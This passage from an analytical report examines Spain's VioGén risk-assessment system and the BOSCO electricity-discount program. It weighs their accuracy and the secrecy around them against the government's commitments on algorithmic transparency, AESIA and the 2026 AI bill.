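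Even if VioGén ranks women correctly by risk, most killings can still follow low ratings. According to Martínez Garay and colleagues, 0.02% of low-risk cases from 2013 to 2015 ended in a killing, compared with 0.32% of high-risk cases, a rate 16 times as high. At those rates, the October 2026 caseload would produce about 18 deaths among low-risk cases and three among high-risk ones, because there are so many more low-risk cases. The actual total for 2026 is smaller, but the larger number of low-risk cases has the same effect. A count of deaths after low ratings, such as the 55 of 98, therefore cannot show on its own that VioGén works badly.

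The researchers also considered what would happen if the state acted on every warning. They assumed about 11,000 cases of special relevance in a year, with 13 killings among them. Jailing every man in those cases before trial would mean locking up 846 men for each killing prevented. The researchers reject that as disproportionate, but they don't object on those grounds to extra police protection for the women, if the state has the staff.

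The ministry's defence is much weaker for repeat violence, which, unlike killings, is not rare. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported being harmed again, according to ministry figures reported by The New York Times. If those rates still hold, between 7,000 and 12,500 of the women now rated at low risk will report new violence. That is enough cases to show which answers on the form are given the wrong weight, and repeat violence is a better test of VioGén than killings are.

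Of the 13 women who had made a complaint in 2026, eight had restraining orders in force when they died. A court had already recognised the danger in those eight cases, so a higher rating would have helped only if it had led to closer protection.

### The dispute in late 2026

In October 2026 the Madrid region, which the People's Party governs, asked for an urgent review of VioGén and its algorithms because only 1% of active cases were rated at high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, 2026). The figure is correct, and the share has risen from about 0.2% in 2015 and 0.85% in 2021. But it does not show that too many women are rated at the lower levels. For that, Madrid would need to know how often women at those levels suffer serious violence.

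The cases of special relevance are a better reason for a review. Baena reports 14,046 such cases at the end of August, 12,915 of them at medium risk. VioGén had flagged these women for possible lethal violence, yet the 2019 deadlines allowed up to 30 days between reassessments at medium risk. In January 2025 the police rated a woman in Benalmádena, on the south coast, at medium risk. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, before her follow-up was due, and police arrested her former partner. The 2025 protocol has a separate procedure for cases of special relevance, which may make up for some of the delay.

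On 1 December Fernando Grande-Marlaska, the interior minister in the caretaker government, announced a new police assessment for VioGén 2 with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). The ministry drew the new risk factors from dozens of killings and attempted killings, as Borraz reported in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026). The next government will have to put the new assessment into use.

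The change addresses one complaint Eticas heard from women and lawyers, who thought the form gave too little weight to psychological abuse and stalking on social media. But factors that are common in killings may be just as common in the thousands of cases that never turn lethal, so the ministry must also compare the two groups before setting the weights. The accuracy figures published so far cover earlier versions of the form.

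## What the government said about AI and what it disclosed

On 22 January 2025, Sánchez attacked the owners of the big social networks in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He made three proposals to other EU leaders, including one to force open the "black box" of social media algorithms (Sánchez, 2025, *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en keynote speech*). A week later, Civio filed its Supreme Court appeal for BOSCO's source code, and in March the state's lawyers filed their opposition.

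The timing is awkward for the government, but the two demands were different. Sánchez wanted the EU to fully enforce its law on online platforms and to strengthen the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, so that its experts could examine social networks without restrictions. He didn't ask the companies to publish their source code. By that standard, the state could have kept BOSCO's code from the public without contradicting him, provided that an independent body could inspect the program.

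No independent body was inspecting BOSCO, and the Interior Ministry never accepted the offer of a confidential audit of VioGén. This lack of outside scrutiny is harder to reconcile with Sánchez's Davos speech than the refusal to give Civio the code, because he wanted something close to a confidential inspection by outside experts for the social networks.

### Demands on companies

Sánchez's later speeches on algorithms were also mostly about private platforms. In February 2025 he promised to deepen "algorithmic transparency", end anonymity on social networks and make platform managers personally responsible for the effects of their content, according to the prime minister's office (La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez announces new initiatives* (2025)). A year later in Dubai he announced five measures against abuses by large platforms, including one that would make it a crime to manipulate algorithms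 and amplify illegal content (La Moncloa's *World Governments Summit 2026* (2026)). At a dinner in March 2026 he objected to "those who design these algorithms" promoting some information at the expense of the rest (La Moncloa's *Mobile World Congress Welcome Dinner* (2026)).

Since 2021, Law 12/2021 has required employers to tell workers' representatives the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects working conditions or access to a job. The state did not give applicants for the electricity discount anything similar, and when Civio sued for BOSCO's code, the state's lawyers fought to keep it secret.

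At the AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Sánchez said that Spain used AI in the public sector for "better public services and less bureaucracy" and that the OECD recognised the country as a leader in the field (Sánchez 2026, *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el plenario*). He said the AI Spain wants is "safe, transparent" and in the general interest, and cited the Charter of Digital Rights and AESIA, the supervisory agency, as national safeguards. He did not promise to publish any program the state uses or to open one to inspection, so the government's promises about its own algorithms have to be found in its laws and policy documents.

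### Commitments that apply to the state

| Commitment | Legal force | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charter of Digital Rights (2021) | None; a statement of principles | Still serves as guidance |
| Article 23 of Law 15/2022 | Binding, but loosely worded | In force |
| AESIA (statute of August 2023) | Royal decree | Exists, without the powers in the AI bill |
| AI bill (May 2026) | None until parliament passes it | Probably lapsed before the November election |
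| Inventory of the state's AI systems | Part of the AI bill | Depends on a new bill or another legal basis |

The Charter includes the principle that people should get reasons in plain language for decisions that public bodies make digitally. BOSCO had been running for almost four years when the government adopted the Charter. Nobody could enforce the principle in court, but the government could have followed it by having the program show applicants which condition they had not met.

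Article 23, part of an equality law, is the most relevant commitment for both BOSCO and VioGén because it covers any algorithm involved in a public body's decisions, whether or not it counts as AI. Public bodies must "favour" mechanisms that take bias, transparency and accountability into account, "where technically feasible", and must promote assessments of possible discrimination. A separate paragraph, which does not include the phrase about feasibility, requires them to give priority to transparency in how they design and use algorithms, and to decisions that people can interpret.

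Releasing BOSCO's code was technically feasible, because the code existed and the state could have copied it. But article 23 sets no deadline and lists nothing that an authority must publish. The Tribunal Supremo cited the article as one of several rules that favour openness, but based Civio's right to the code on the Transparency Act.

Discrimination assessments could matter more for VioGén, because the ministry has the data to check whether the system underestimates the danger to women born abroad. Under Article 23, public bodies are to promote these assessments, but the ministry does not have to publish them.

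### AESIA and the missing supervisor

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court wrote that no independent supervisory authorities existed to guarantee that programs like BOSCO work properly. The statute of AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, was two years old by then. In New Delhi, Sánchez described AESIA as the first agency of its kind in Europe. His statement and the court's can both be true, because AESIA supervises AI and BOSCO follows fixed rules.

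AESIA also had limited power within its own field. Spanish authorities can impose penalties only if an act of parliament defines the offences and sanctions, as Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026) explains. The government's AI bill was meant to define them for breaches of the EU's AI Act. Until parliament passes such a law, AESIA can advise and run test programmes, but Spanish law gives it no list of offences to penalise.

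AESIA's independence was also incomplete. The bill in Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026) gave the government six months from its entry into force to propose a new legal status for the agency. The new rules had to protect AESIA from instructions by any public or private body, fix its directors' terms and limit the grounds for dismissing them. The bill would also have put AESIA in charge of AI used to influence elections, but only once the new status was in force. The government evidently thought the existing guarantees were too weak for that task.

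AESIA would not have supervised VioGén even under the bill. It would have supervised high-risk AI in essential services and benefits, while the General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges, would have supervised AI used by the police. The bill's preamble justifies this by citing the AI Act's requirement that supervisors of police systems be especially independent.

The council is more independent of the Interior Ministry than an agency attached to another ministry would be. But judges may use VioGén's ratings when they decide on restraining orders, so the council would be checking a tool that judges rely on. It would also need technical staff or help from AESIA, which the bill allowed. The cabinet's slides, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (La Moncloa, 2026), present AESIA as the system's "arbiter", although decisions of the joint committee that AESIA was to chair would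 not have bound the council.

Public bodies would not have faced fines. A company that used a banned AI system could have faced a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. If a ministry had done the same, the supervisor would have declared the breach, issued a warning and, if necessary, ordered measures to stop or correct it. The AI Act lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies, and there is a reasonable case for not doing so, since a fine on a ministry mostly moves public money from one budget to another. An order to correct a program would do more for the people it affects, provided that the ministry obeys it, though the delay over BOSCO's code is a reason to doubt that it always would.

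### The inventory and its exceptions

The cabinet approved a draft of the AI law in March 2025 and said it would use the urgent procedure, according to ESMARTCITY (2025). It approved the final bill on 26 May 2026. Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, called Spain a world leader in regulating AI and denied that regulation and innovation compete.

His ministry said that the bill promoted algorithmic transparency, and mainly cited an inventory of AI systems used in the state's administrative procedures. The AI Act does not require this inventory, but the government added it after many participants in the public consultation asked for measures on the state's own use of AI. It was to include systems that are not high-risk. The inventory is the best evidence that the government was willing to apply its ideas about transparency to itself.

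However, Article 12 of the bill required the inventory to list only each system's category and the names of its supplier, the body using it and any other companies involved in selling it. A royal decree could have added more, but the article itself did not require an explanation of how a system reaches its results, or its code.

The inventory was for AI systems, so it probably would not have included BOSCO. One clause of article 12 refers to "each algorithm or AI system", so a broadly worded decree might have covered simpler programs, but the rest of the article mentions only AI.

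The list had wide exceptions, which covered military and national security systems, critical infrastructure, research, and anything directly or indirectly related to the cybersecurity of state systems. They also covered systems that protect the integrity of benefits and contributions or detect fraud, which could have removed many Social Security algorithms from the list. An authority could leave out any system if publicity might make an attack on the service more likely, though it had to substantiate that risk.

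The bill also made an exception to the inventory wherever one of the limits on disclosure in article 14 of the Transparency Act might apply, such as public security or intellectual property. The state had relied on those limits to withhold BOSCO's code. The bill referred to them but did not mention the balancing test that the Tribunal Supremo had insisted on eight months earlier. Still, an exception from the inventory would not have changed the Transparency Act, so anyone could still have requested the information.

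The bill would have restricted such requests in one area, tax fraud. It would have amended the general tax law to keep anti-fraud algorithms confidential where disclosure could make them less effective or help people evade tax. The tax agency could not have shown them to the public, the taxpayers concerned or bodies outside tax administration. Fraud detection needs some secrecy, because people who know what triggers an inspection can avoid it. But a ban that covered even outside public bodies could have made independent checks difficult, and the amendment provided no confidential alternative.

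The bill reached the economy committee of Congress on 8 June 2026, and the documentation service was still preparing material on it in August (Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026)). Pending bills expire when Congress is dissolved before an election, so this one has very probably lapsed. The next government can reintroduce it, change it or drop the inventory, but it will still need a law on penalties to apply the AI Act fully.

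### Whether the AI Act reaches the two programs

The AI Act applies directly in Spain, whatever happens to the bill. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding eligibility for essential public benefits and police assessments of a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Judged only by purpose, VioGén clearly belongs on the list, and there is a good case for including BOSCO. But the list covers only systems that meet the Act's definition of AI.

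BOSCO is almost certainly too simple to count as an AI system under the EU's AI Act. The Act's definition depends on a system's ability to infer how to produce its results, and the preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The main European law on risky algorithms therefore does not cover BOSCO, even though the program decides by itself who gets the electricity discount.

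VioGén is harder to classify. It predicts violence using weights derived from past cases, which is typical of an AI system. But the finished program only adds up fixed numbers, and the academics who studied the 2019 version described it as classical statistics without AI. A version that learns from data would almost certainly count as AI.

The classification would require the police to assign human oversight to people with the right training and authority, make sure that the data they enter are relevant, and assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. Under the first duty, a supervisor could ask whether officers have the time and training to question the automatic rating, which they keep in 95% of cases. These duties would not give outside researchers access to the case records.

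The EU has postponed the duties for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use, the Act as adopted in 2024 gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply, unless a significant change in design makes the duties apply sooner. VioGén could therefore run for more than three years before the duties apply, but the ministry could carry out and publish an assessment of it now.

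### Radar COVID and VeriPol

The government has chosen to publish source code before. It put the code online for Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, which warned people who had been near somebody infected with the coronavirus.

But the Radar COVID app was an unusual case. In April 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had recommended that governments publish the code of such apps so that independent experts could check them. The Spanish government also had a strong reason to earn people's trust, because it needed millions of them to install the app voluntarily. People who need the electricity discount have to go through BOSCO whether they trust it or not. Radar COVID shows that publication was possible, but it is weaker evidence of how the government behaves when it has nothing to gain from openness.

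VeriPol is weaker evidence in the government's favour. The National Police introduced this program in 2018 to spot false robbery reports by analysing their wording, so an error could turn a victim into a suspect. According to Civio, the police stopped using it in October 2024 because its results had no validity in court proceedings. Dropping it was sensible, but given that reason, transparency seems to have played little part in the decision.

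### The comparison with Galicia

The strongest evidence for the charge of hypocrisy is that the government promised transparent public algorithms in the Charter and in article 23, yet its lawyers were still opposing the release of BOSCO's code at the hearing in July 2025, after the Transparency Council had withdrawn from the case. The speeches about social networks are weaker evidence, because inspecting a platform that shapes public debate carries different risks from publishing the code of a government database.

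The government, through its digital ministry, said in May 2026 that Spain had combined support for AI with human oversight and stronger transparency. It can cite an agency that it created before EU law required one and an inventory that EU law does not require. But the agency could not supervise either BOSCO or VioGén, and the inventory remained a proposal.

Secrecy about public algorithms extends beyond Sánchez's government. The People's Party, his main rival, governs Galicia, where the regional parliament passed its own AI law in April 2025 (Xunta de Galicia's *Lei 2/2025, do 2 de abril, para o desenvolvemento e o impulso* (2025)). The BOSCO judgment does not guarantee access to every public algorithm, and on 21 September 2026, a year after the ruling, Civio reported that the Galician government had refused to release its job-matching model.

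The national government had years to release BOSCO's code before any court ordered it to, and Galicia's refusal does not excuse that. But the refusal makes it less likely that the change of government will settle the matter. A month after Civio's report, Madrid's regional government, run by the same party as Galicia's, was calling for an urgent review of VioGén's algorithms, which the Socialists still controlled.
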